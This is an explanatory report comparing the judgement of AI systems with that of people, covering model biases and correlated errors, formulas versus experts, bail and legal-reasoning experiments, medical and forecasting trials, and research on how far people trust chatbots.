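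The evidence on whether AI systems make the same errors as people is mixed. Jev was much less prone to anchoring than the legal professionals in a similar task. When the dice total went from 3 to 9, its implied sentence rose by 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months for the professionals. It also rejected a failing investment in all 2,000 attempts, whether or not money had already gone into it. But when Jev chose between two safety programmes, it picked the one that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time with the options in one order and only 65.6% of the time with the order reversed. A person who checked Jev only for typical human errors could easily miss this order effect.

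In other cases, people and AI systems do seem to make some of the same errors. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models and 35 Polish clinicians invented cases of people with conditions such as autism. Neither group showed significant anchoring. In both groups, ratings of how well people functioned were not significantly related to decisions about whether they needed long-term care, although the sample was small.

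The models also interpreted the legal phrase "basic life needs" much as the physicians did, to mean mainly eating, washing and moving about. Most of the psychologists included communication and relationships, and they granted support more often. A physician who asked one of these models for a second opinion might just get an answer based on the assumption she had already made.

Machine errors are also easier to correct than human ones. A company can test a model on 10,000 invented cases overnight, change its instructions and test it again, which would be impossible with a team of underwriters. Some changes help more than others. When Feng and colleagues had models write down their criteria before judging, 16% fewer verdicts changed with the order. When Kraishan told models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering, their anchoring score fell by only 0.015, which could have been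 chance.

People are slower to retrain than AI systems, and knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it. But an underwriter can remember an odd case from last year and mention it to a colleague, even if no one planned a test for it.

### One mistake in a million decisions

Suppose 1,000 clerks handle a million benefit claims, and each clerk wrongly rejects 1% of them because of some quirk of his own. Together they make 10,000 wrong rejections, as would a single model with the same error rate. But a claimant wrongly rejected by one clerk can apply again and will probably get a different clerk without that quirk. If the model's mistake is a bias, the model will reject her every time. Its 10,000 wrong rejections are also likely to fall on one group, such as people with unusual work histories.

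A uniform mistake is easier to correct than 1,000 different ones, because an auditor can find the pattern and engineers can then fix it for everyone at once.

Averaging several copies of the model won't help, any more than it helped the café's steady ordering agent. Arbuzov gives a more general formula, which also covers judges who share only some of their bias:

variance of the average bias = *σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*]

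Here *k* is the number of judges, *σ*² measures how much bias varies from judge to judge, and *ρ* is the correlation between the biases of judges on the same panel. If the biases are independent, *ρ* is 0 and a panel of 12 cuts the variance to a twelfth. If the 12 have similar training and *ρ* is 0.9, the bracketed term is 0.9 + 0.1/12, or about 0.91, so the panel reduces variance only as much as about 1.1 independent judges would. For copies of one model with the same instructions, *ρ* is 1 and the bracketed term stays at 1 however many copies there are.

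The panel's verdicts become more consistent because random noise still averages out, so someone who takes consistency as a sign of accuracy will trust the panel too much.

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Such correlations can be high even without shared bias, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. For example, two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the models had probably also seen some of the outcomes in training.

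A stricter comparison measures how often models repeat one another's mistakes beyond what chance would produce. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three models judged health answers on which a version of Jev had made 92 mistakes. They gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% if errors were independent. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that three model judges all disagreed with a human voter in 15.8% of comparisons, against an expected 3.5%. But each comparison had only one voter, who may sometimes have been wrong.

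Even a good baseline depends partly on researchers' choices. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any group of judges will err together on hard questions, and that researchers usually identify hard questions by seeing which ones many models get wrong. Still, panels of models have done little better than single models in practice. When Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of three strong models on answers of similar quality, the rate of changed verdicts was 24.5%, compared with 25.0% for the best single model.

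People share errors too. The disease problem shifted most of its readers in the same direction, so a vote among them would not have corrected the error. But the insurance audit suggests that professionals also differ a great deal in their judgments. When those differences are independent, averaging several opinions removes much of the error.

Having a variety of decision-makers can be worthwhile even if each is a little less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would. For example, a hospital's patients benefit when it replaces its own scoring method with a more accurate model. But if every hospital then adopts that model, a patient whose cancer it misses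 can seek a second opinion elsewhere and get the same wrong answer.

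## Who decides better in courts, clinics and forecasting contests?

To find out whether a model would miss fewer tumours than a hospital's doctors, someone has to compare the two at the same job, because laboratory tests of bias don't measure that. Researchers have made such comparisons in several professions, but "better" means something different in each. Anyone can check a forecast later against what happened. Whether a judge has applied a rule correctly depends on someone's reading of the law, and when a judge has to choose between a harsh rule and a fair result, lawyers may not even agree that there is a correct answer.

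### Formulas against experts

The best-known comparison is the 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, in which the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or simple formulas better predict outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, from the facts of a case. About 20 studies existed at the time, and they strongly favoured the formulas.

In one early study of psychiatric patients who received shock therapy, a formula predicted how well they would do much more accurately than the psychiatric staff did. This was despite a staff meeting deciding afterwards how well each patient had done, which probably made the staff's predictions look more accurate than they were. Some of the formula's inputs were vague impressions of the kind that psychiatrists form in their daily work. This suggests that the staff noticed useful things about their patients but combined them badly.

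*Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with an even-handed analysis of how clinicians reason. Later research also mostly found that formulas did as well as experts or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface in which Meehl put the share that favoured the experts at no more than 5%. The published analysis was slightly more favourable to experts. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of counting, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies and experts in 6 to 16%. The rest were close to ties, although a formula that only ties with an expert may still be worth using because it is cheaper.

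Recht (2025) argues that formulas win such contests almost by definition. Meehl's comparisons used few possible outcomes, machine-readable facts, and a score averaged over many cases. Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients with a certain record recover. A formula that predicts recovery for all of them is right 70% of the time. A doctor who predicts recovery for 70 and relapse for 30, but can't tell which patients will relapse, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Nobody who has only the record can expect to beat 70%.

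To do better than a formula, an expert needs information that the formula lacks. In Meehl's example, a man goes to the cinema every week, so a formula gives a high probability that he will go tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But such decisive facts are rare, and an expert can easily mistake a hunch for one. If a doctor overrules the formula for ten of her 100 patients, she improves on it only if she is right about more than five.

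Recht's argument also shows how narrow the contest was, because the experts got no credit for deciding which outcomes were worth predicting or for noticing that a patient didn't fit any of the categories on the form.

Formulas have had less of an advantage in medical diagnosis. They rarely did better than doctors in the few studies that compared the two directly. A method that raised fewer false alarms generally missed more cases, so the choice between formula and doctor often depended on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as it did with the biopsy.

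### Bail and the missing outcomes

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues compared a statistical model with judges in New York City, who decide whether people who have been arrested can go home before trial. Under state law, the judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The model, which was not a language model, predicted this risk from facts such as the defendant's criminal record and current charge.

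Such a model is hard to check because researchers can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose two men have identical records. The judge releases one, who is calm and has brought his family, and jails the other, who is shouting at his lawyer. The first man returns for his trial. A model that has only the records will predict that the second would have returned too, and researchers cannot check that prediction.

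Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Cases reached judges largely through the luck of the schedule, so lenient and strict judges should have dealt with similar defendants. The method works roughly like this:

1. Take a lenient judge who releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge who releases 80.
2. Start with the 90 people the lenient judge released. The researchers know what all of them went on to do.
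3. Use the model to choose the ten riskiest of the 90, and count them as jailed.
4. The model and the strict judge have now each released 80 people, so compare how many failed to return.

The model only jails additional people, so the researchers don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done if released. By this test, the model chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did. Judges also released about half of the defendants the model rated in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to return to court.

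The study's most famous estimates are that, with the model making the decisions, crime by released defendants could fall by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or the number in jail could fall by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates are less secure than the comparison between lenient and strict judges because they depend on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done, based on released defendants with similar records.

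Critics have asked whether the judges were making mistakes at all. A judge who releases a risky defendant may know that the defendant would lose his job if jailed, or may know something reassuring that isn't in the data. The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested this with the same New York cases. He looked for patterns of decisions that could not be explained even if each judge predicted risk accurately, had some private information and pursued her own aims. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The evidence against those judges is strong, but the other judges' decisions are compatible with good predictions and unusual priorities, so the study does not show that a model would improve on them.

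A model can make unfair mistakes too. According to later estimates from New York, a sophisticated algorithm discriminated against Black defendants even though race was not among its inputs, because other inputs differed systematically between Black and white defendants who posed the same risk. Selective labels were part of the cause, since developers normally train such models only on people whom judges released. When researchers corrected for this and removed the differences, the new algorithms were both fairer and more accurate.

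Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what would happen if a model replaced the judges. In real courts, judges get a score or a recommendation and can ignore it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial of this arrangement in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received risk scores in randomly chosen cases before deciding between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return.

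Randomisation is another way around the selective labels problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. Without scores, judges release 120 people who go on to misbehave, and with scores they release 100. Both halves should contain about the same number of people who would misbehave if released, so the judges with scores must have detained about 20 more of them, and we can work this out without knowing which 20. In the real trial, the scores did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and the scores alone would have done worse than the judges. The scores came from a fairly simple points system, so a better model might have helped more.

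Advice can still change decisions without improving predictions. Albright (2024) studied courts where bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges get less of the blame if someone they release on a tool's advice commits a violent crime. Across the wider research, however, *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

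A good model probably predicts misconduct on bail better than many judges do, but courts have not yet gained much from that. Bail decisions also depend on values, such as how many people a city should be willing to jail to prevent one missed hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided that question by holding either the jail population or the amount of crime fixed.

### A war criminal's appeal

No later event shows whether a judge decided a legal question correctly. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran therefore used experiments that other researchers had already run on US federal judges. Those researchers had worked out the legally correct answers in advance.

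*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A court had convicted an army chief of aiding another army that attacked civilians, and the question was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some participants read a precedent for upholding the conviction, and others read one for overturning it. The defendant's character also varied, though it was not supposed to matter. He was either a remorseful man who had joined a reconciliation commission after the war or an unrepentant one who had mocked the tribunal.

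The original studies tested 31 judges and 91 law students. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 100 times. GPT-4o and the students generally followed the precedent, whether or not the defendant was remorseful. The judges gave the precedent little weight and were harder on the unrepentant defendant. When the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in every run, but only 40% of the judges upheld it.

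The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, so only about eight judges saw each one. The small groups may explain the strange result that judges upheld the remorseful man's conviction more often when the precedent favored him than when it went against him. The judges were also free to depart from the precedent, and one might argue that remorse is evidence of what the defendant had intended. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because the trial judgment was too long for it, so it had to work from a summary.

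None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so anyone reading those reasons would have thought they had decided the case on the law. AI models' explanations also often leave out hints that changed their answers.

### A car accident in two states

Critics objected that judges rarely deal with war crimes, so Posner and Saran (2026) used a car accident in *Silicon Formalism*. A passenger is badly injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would allow her the full amount, but Kansas law would cap it at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

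Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota uses a vaguer standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The original experimenters took this to be the state where both friends lived. In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and the friends lived in the other. The experimenters also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

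GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs. The 61 judges did so 52% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Their results varied enormously between versions:

| Court | Place of accident | Correct result | Judges correct, sympathetic plaintiff | Judges correct, sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Full award | 100% | 75% |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Limited award | 33% | 100% |
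| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Full award | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Limited award | 18% | 33% |

Some versions had more judges than others, which pulled the overall figure down. If all eight versions count equally, the judges were right 61% of the time, and 77% of the time in the four Wyoming versions. The Wyoming figure is probably the fairest comparison with GPT-5's perfect score, because the Wyoming rule leaves little room for disagreement.

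The judges seem to have disliked the limit on damages. Only 31% of them applied it, although 46% should have. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 consistently favoured the more sympathetic person.

The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, conditions that no real court would impose. The 200 runs of GPT-5 are closer to asking one judge the same questions repeatedly than to asking 200 judges. They show how consistent the model is, but not how a variety of models would decide.

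Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time, GPT-4o was right in 90% of its decisions, and GPT-4.1 was right in only 50%. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the friends lived. This made it right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, so a court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

### Is a strict rule-follower a good judge?

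Posner and Saran doubt that the judges were wrong every time they departed from the expected answer. They think the South Dakota standard lets a judge weigh several connections to each state. One judge who chose Kansas pointed out that the friends had rented the car there and the plaintiff had been treated there. On that reading, the judge used discretion the law allows, and the gap between judges and models is smaller than it looks. Other judges made plain mistakes, such as getting the plaintiff's home state wrong.

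Some judges may have understood the law but decided that applying it would be unjust. Legal realists, who study how judges behave in practice, have long argued that judges do this and that the law sometimes improves as a result. For example, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's limit as unconstitutional in 2019, after the experiment took place in 2017 and 2018. At least a dozen other state supreme courts have struck down similar limits.

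But someone has to pay what a judge considers just, and in this case the driver would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself. Two passengers with the same injuries could also receive very different sums depending on which judge they got, a variation that an insurer would call noise.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner pointed out that law students also apply the law more rigidly than judges do, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The question doesn't settle much, because people have other reasons for not wanting students as judges, including their ignorance of most of the law and their inexperience with witnesses. Someone could reject students for those reasons and still wish that judges followed precedent as students do.

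Posner also argued that AI learns the "official story" of law, in which judges simply apply the rules, because that is what judges write in their opinions. This would explain why he and Saran could not get GPT-4o to decide the war crimes appeal as the judges had. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found a more complicated pattern in six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, that compared three models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, but they ignored the legal rules when told to decide by what was just.

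Strict rule-following is therefore at least partly a response to instructions. The models lacked the human habit of giving weight to both considerations at once. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the people involved, or to predict what a judge would do, but remained far more rigid than people. They also varied much less than people from one decision to the next. Katz and Zamir tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer leading models, and newer ones may balance the two considerations better.

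For close cases, Posner would rather have a human toss the coin, "so we can argue about it", partly because the arguments an AI system writes may not be what led to its decision. That is true, but the arguments the judges gave in the war crimes appeal may not have been what led to their decisions either.

These experiments show that the best models can apply a stated rule to an invented case more reliably than judges working in a hurry. Nobody's money or freedom was at stake, and the experimenters decided which answers counted as correct. When a rule produces a harsh result, whether GPT-5 or the judges decided better depends on one's view of a judge's role.

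### Finding cancer and treating patients

Medicine has the best evidence from real decisions. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI software first rated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest ratings.

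Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and it caused no more false alarms. The percentages mean:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + cancers found before the next screening)

Nobody knows about every cancer at the time of the scan, so the researchers waited to see which women were diagnosed later. This is a much better standard of correctness than another doctor's opinion, but a method can score higher on it without reducing the number of cancers that appear later. If one method finds 300 cancers and 100 more appear later, its sensitivity is 75%. If a second method finds 400 and 100 still appear later, its sensitivity is 80%. Some of the extra 100 cancers the second method finds may be slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone.

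The number of cancers that appear between screenings is therefore an important check. It was 12% lower with AI, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The trial gives good evidence that AI can replace much of the second radiologist's work without making screening worse, and weaker evidence that patients end up healthier. It did not test AI alone, because a radiologist still decided which women to call back.

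Screening involves one narrow question, but language models can advise on almost any part of a doctor's work, where the right decision is harder to identify. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to manage the patients in five written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors using it. Experts wrote the marking scheme, so the scores measure agreement with those experts, not what would have happened to the patients.

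Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a language model during 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes, and the clinicians decided how to respond. Independent doctors later reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards.

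There are several possible reasons for this. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover whatever the clinician does, so even an improvement in care could be hard to detect. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the treatment, and the reviewers saw only the notes. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study and had an interest in a good result.

Both trials used models that are now old, so they probably understate the medical knowledge in current models. Benefits to patients would be just as hard to measure with a better model. Treatment also involves value judgments that no reviewer can mark as correct, such as whether a few more months of life are worth a drug's side effects.

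### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting contests avoid most of these difficulties. The questions concern real events, everyone answers before the outcome is known, and the outcome shows who was right. In September 2026, as AFP reported, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and another came second. The contest is open to both people and machines.

Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the contest, compares each forecaster with the others who answered the same question:

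peer score = 100 × [ln *p* − average of ln *q*]

Here *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and each *q* is the probability that another forecaster gave to it. Suppose you put the chance of a strike at 80% and your only rival puts it at 50%. If the strike happens, you score 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 47 points. If it doesn't, you score 100 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about −92, because you gave that outcome only a 20% chance.

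The penalty for confident mistakes makes it best to report the probability you actually believe. If you believe the chance is 70%, you can expect to gain an average of about 8 points against this rival by reporting 70%, but to lose about 7 by exaggerating to 90%.

A high place in the Cup also takes persistence. Metaculus averages each score over the time a question is open, counts any time without a forecast as zero, and adds up the results. A good forecaster can therefore gain by answering every question early and updating often. An AI system can do this all day, which most human competitors can't because they have jobs. That is a real advantage in practice, but it means the Cup measures persistence as well as judgement.

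A separate Metaculus comparison is more informative about judgement because it pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that, for questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. That lead is like giving the actual outcome a 50.13% chance when the other side gives it 50%. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points, which is like giving the outcome a 61% chance when the other side gives it 50%.

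A tie doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, since a few surprising events could have hidden a modest difference. But these professionals are among the best human forecasters, so most people would presumably do worse than either team. AI forecasters are also changing so quickly that any comparison from 2025 is a poor guide to what they can do now.

The contest leaves out two parts of a decision. The first is choosing the questions, which people did, picking ones with clear answers and a deadline. The second is deciding what to do, which a forecast doesn't settle any more than an estimate of a patient's risk of cancer does.

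## Do people overestimate or underestimate machine judgement?

Most people judge an AI system from a handful of conversations rather than its forecasting scores, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. A patient may trust a chatbot's diagnosis because it is clearly written, while her doctor dismisses the same chatbot because it once miscounted the letters in a word. Neither clear writing nor a counting mistake reveals much about how good the chatbot is at diagnosis.

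### Why fluent text is convincing

Anthropomorphism means crediting a non-human thing with human traits it may lack, and it takes very little to trigger. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles, and the viewers described pursuit, fear and escape. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss an evolutionary explanation in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. An animal wastes only a little energy if it mistakes a windblown bush for a predator, but it may die if it fails to recognise a real one.

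Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA only matched simple patterns in what people typed, yet users credited it with understanding and empathy. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect. Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with modern chatbots. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance may simply produce a stronger illusion.

Until recently, only people could hold an open-ended conversation, so fluent language was good evidence of a mind. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) suggests that people still treat it that way. Fluency is a fairly useful sign of knowledge in people, because someone who can explain in detail how to treat a burn has usually studied the subject. But a language model can write an equally polished explanation of the wrong treatment.

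Even people with technical knowledge describe AI in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They accept that such terms are often useful, but question some of the assumptions behind them, such as the idea that a model should take tests designed for people. A law exam, for example, doesn't test many skills that nearly every law graduate has, so a model that passes may lack them.

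Capraro also describes a reverse error, in which people conclude that because a machine can talk like a person, people must think like machines. This is a hypothesis, and he has no direct evidence for it yet. If he is right, someone could judge a chatbot accurately and still rely on it too much, because they underrate the doctor they could have asked instead.

### Guessing from one good answer

Users can't test a chatbot on every question they might ask, so they have to generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people do this. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a certain question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of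 task.

Some of the inferences people made about models would have been sensible if the model were a person. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out each football player's position after several players had swapped. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve another problem with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

A more capable model can give its users worse results if they overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this and asks it nothing else, so every answer is right. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not elementary calculus. If its user sees it solve an advanced problem, assumes it can also do elementary ones, and asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

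Vafa and colleagues used their data to estimate how well people's expectations would match the results of eight models. They scored each expectation like this:

score = *y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's confidence that it will, and *α* is the weight on not trusting wrong answers. The researchers then divided the total by the highest possible score. When *α* was 1, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When *α* was 99, which suits someone who would use a model only if she were at least 99% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392.

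Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is too small to give that conclusion much support, especially with a sample of 500 question pairs. The scores do suggest a more basic problem with all eight models. At the highest setting, nearly all of the score comes from questions that the model gets wrong, so a score near 0.38 means that people would give those wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right.

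### Advice that was nearly always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how having a chatbot available affects whether people admit they don't know an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

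These are the shares of questions that people declined to answer when no money was at stake:

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live chatbot, on request | 36% | 6% |
| Recorded chatbot answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| Recorded answers, with participants rating their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| Recorded answers, without confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| Recorded answers, shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

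In the last three experiments, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. Confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The chatbot's users answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right without it.

Other participants in those three experiments gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If *p* is the chance of being right, then:

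expected gain from answering = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents

So answering makes money on average only when *p* is above 50%. In the first experiment with these payments, people without AI got 33% of questions right, declined 21% and got the rest wrong, which works out to a loss of about 8 cents over six questions. People with AI got 17% right and declined 2%, a loss of about 38 cents. If their average confidence of 74 had been accurate, they would have gained about 28 cents.

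Money made people more careful. They asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but with AI they still declined only 2 to 8% of questions.

Sensible delegation may at least partly explain these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't because the advice was so bad. The participants had no easy way to know that it was bad. Someone whose own chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to trust another one, and several leading models often answered most of these questions correctly. The experiments show that people fail to notice when a chatbot is bad at a task, but showing that people trust chatbots too much in general would require a similar test with advice that is usually right.

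### Failing for an unrelated reason

The opposite error, anthropocentric bias, is to deny that a system has an ability because it lacks the human form of it, or because an unrelated obstacle made it fail. Psychologists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). A nervous student may know the material and still fail the exam.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that researchers often forget this distinction when a language model fails. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can recognise good grammar. If she asks it whether a sentence is grammatical, the model also has to understand a question about grammar. She could instead compare the probabilities the model gives to a correct sentence and an incorrect one, and the model may pass this test even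 if it failed the first.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people and machines can score differently on a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A machine can also have an ability but use it in an unfamiliar way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added two numbers without the method taught in school.

This defence is easy to abuse, because an enthusiast can blame any failure on some obstacle. The claim is only worth taking seriously if the system succeeds once someone removes the obstacle. Competence may also matter less to users than to scientists. A hospital that can't remove the obstacle has to plan for the model's failures, whatever their cause.

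### When people reject good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that participants followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people, which they called algorithm appreciation.

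The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants saw the model make mistakes and Logg's mostly just received advice. Consistent with this explanation, Vafa and colleagues estimate that seeing a model answer one question wrongly has a 46% chance of changing how well a person expects it to do on another, compared with 32% for a correct answer.

Reacting more strongly to mistakes than to correct answers is often reasonable. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). One correct answer raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 61% (95/155), while one wrong answer lowers that chance to 11% (5/45). The error people made in Dietvorst's experiments was turning to a human forecaster who made bigger mistakes.

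People may also change their minds about machine judgement when they see it done well. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but felt more positive about it once they saw how good it could be. Liking the advice doesn't prove it is right, though, since ethical questions rarely have an agreed answer to check it against.

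*The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes experiments in which text got better ratings when it was labelled as written by a person. AI judges also showed this bias, by about 26 percentage points, so human pride can't be the whole explanation.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

One argument about AI reasoning led people to both overestimate and underestimate it within a few weeks. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty could be increased in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

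Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk puzzle, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero as the number of disks rose. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

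Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the experiment:

- **Length.** Some models stopped partway through a long list of moves and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short.
- **Impossible puzzles.** In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain rules. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, but the researchers had counted these cases as failures.
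- **Format.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models nearly always succeeded, although he ran too few trials to be sure.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the longest Tower of Hanoi ones but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40, long before a model could have run out of space. They also defended their ban on programs by comparing the test to a maths exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

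Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that each side was partly right. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer an obstacle, but it still struggled at about eight disks. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, however, it handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

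Then Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a model and collected answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each copy is right with probability *p* and there is only one plausible wrong answer, then:

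chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Suppose *p*, the chance that one copy gets a move right, is 99%. A single copy would almost certainly make a mistake within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of four votes cuts the chance of a wrong decision to about one in 100 million per move, which gives the system about a 99% chance of finishing all million moves correctly. Fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough. The result shows that models can carry out a plan accurately, but because people had divided up the task, it doesn't show that a model could have managed the whole job alone.

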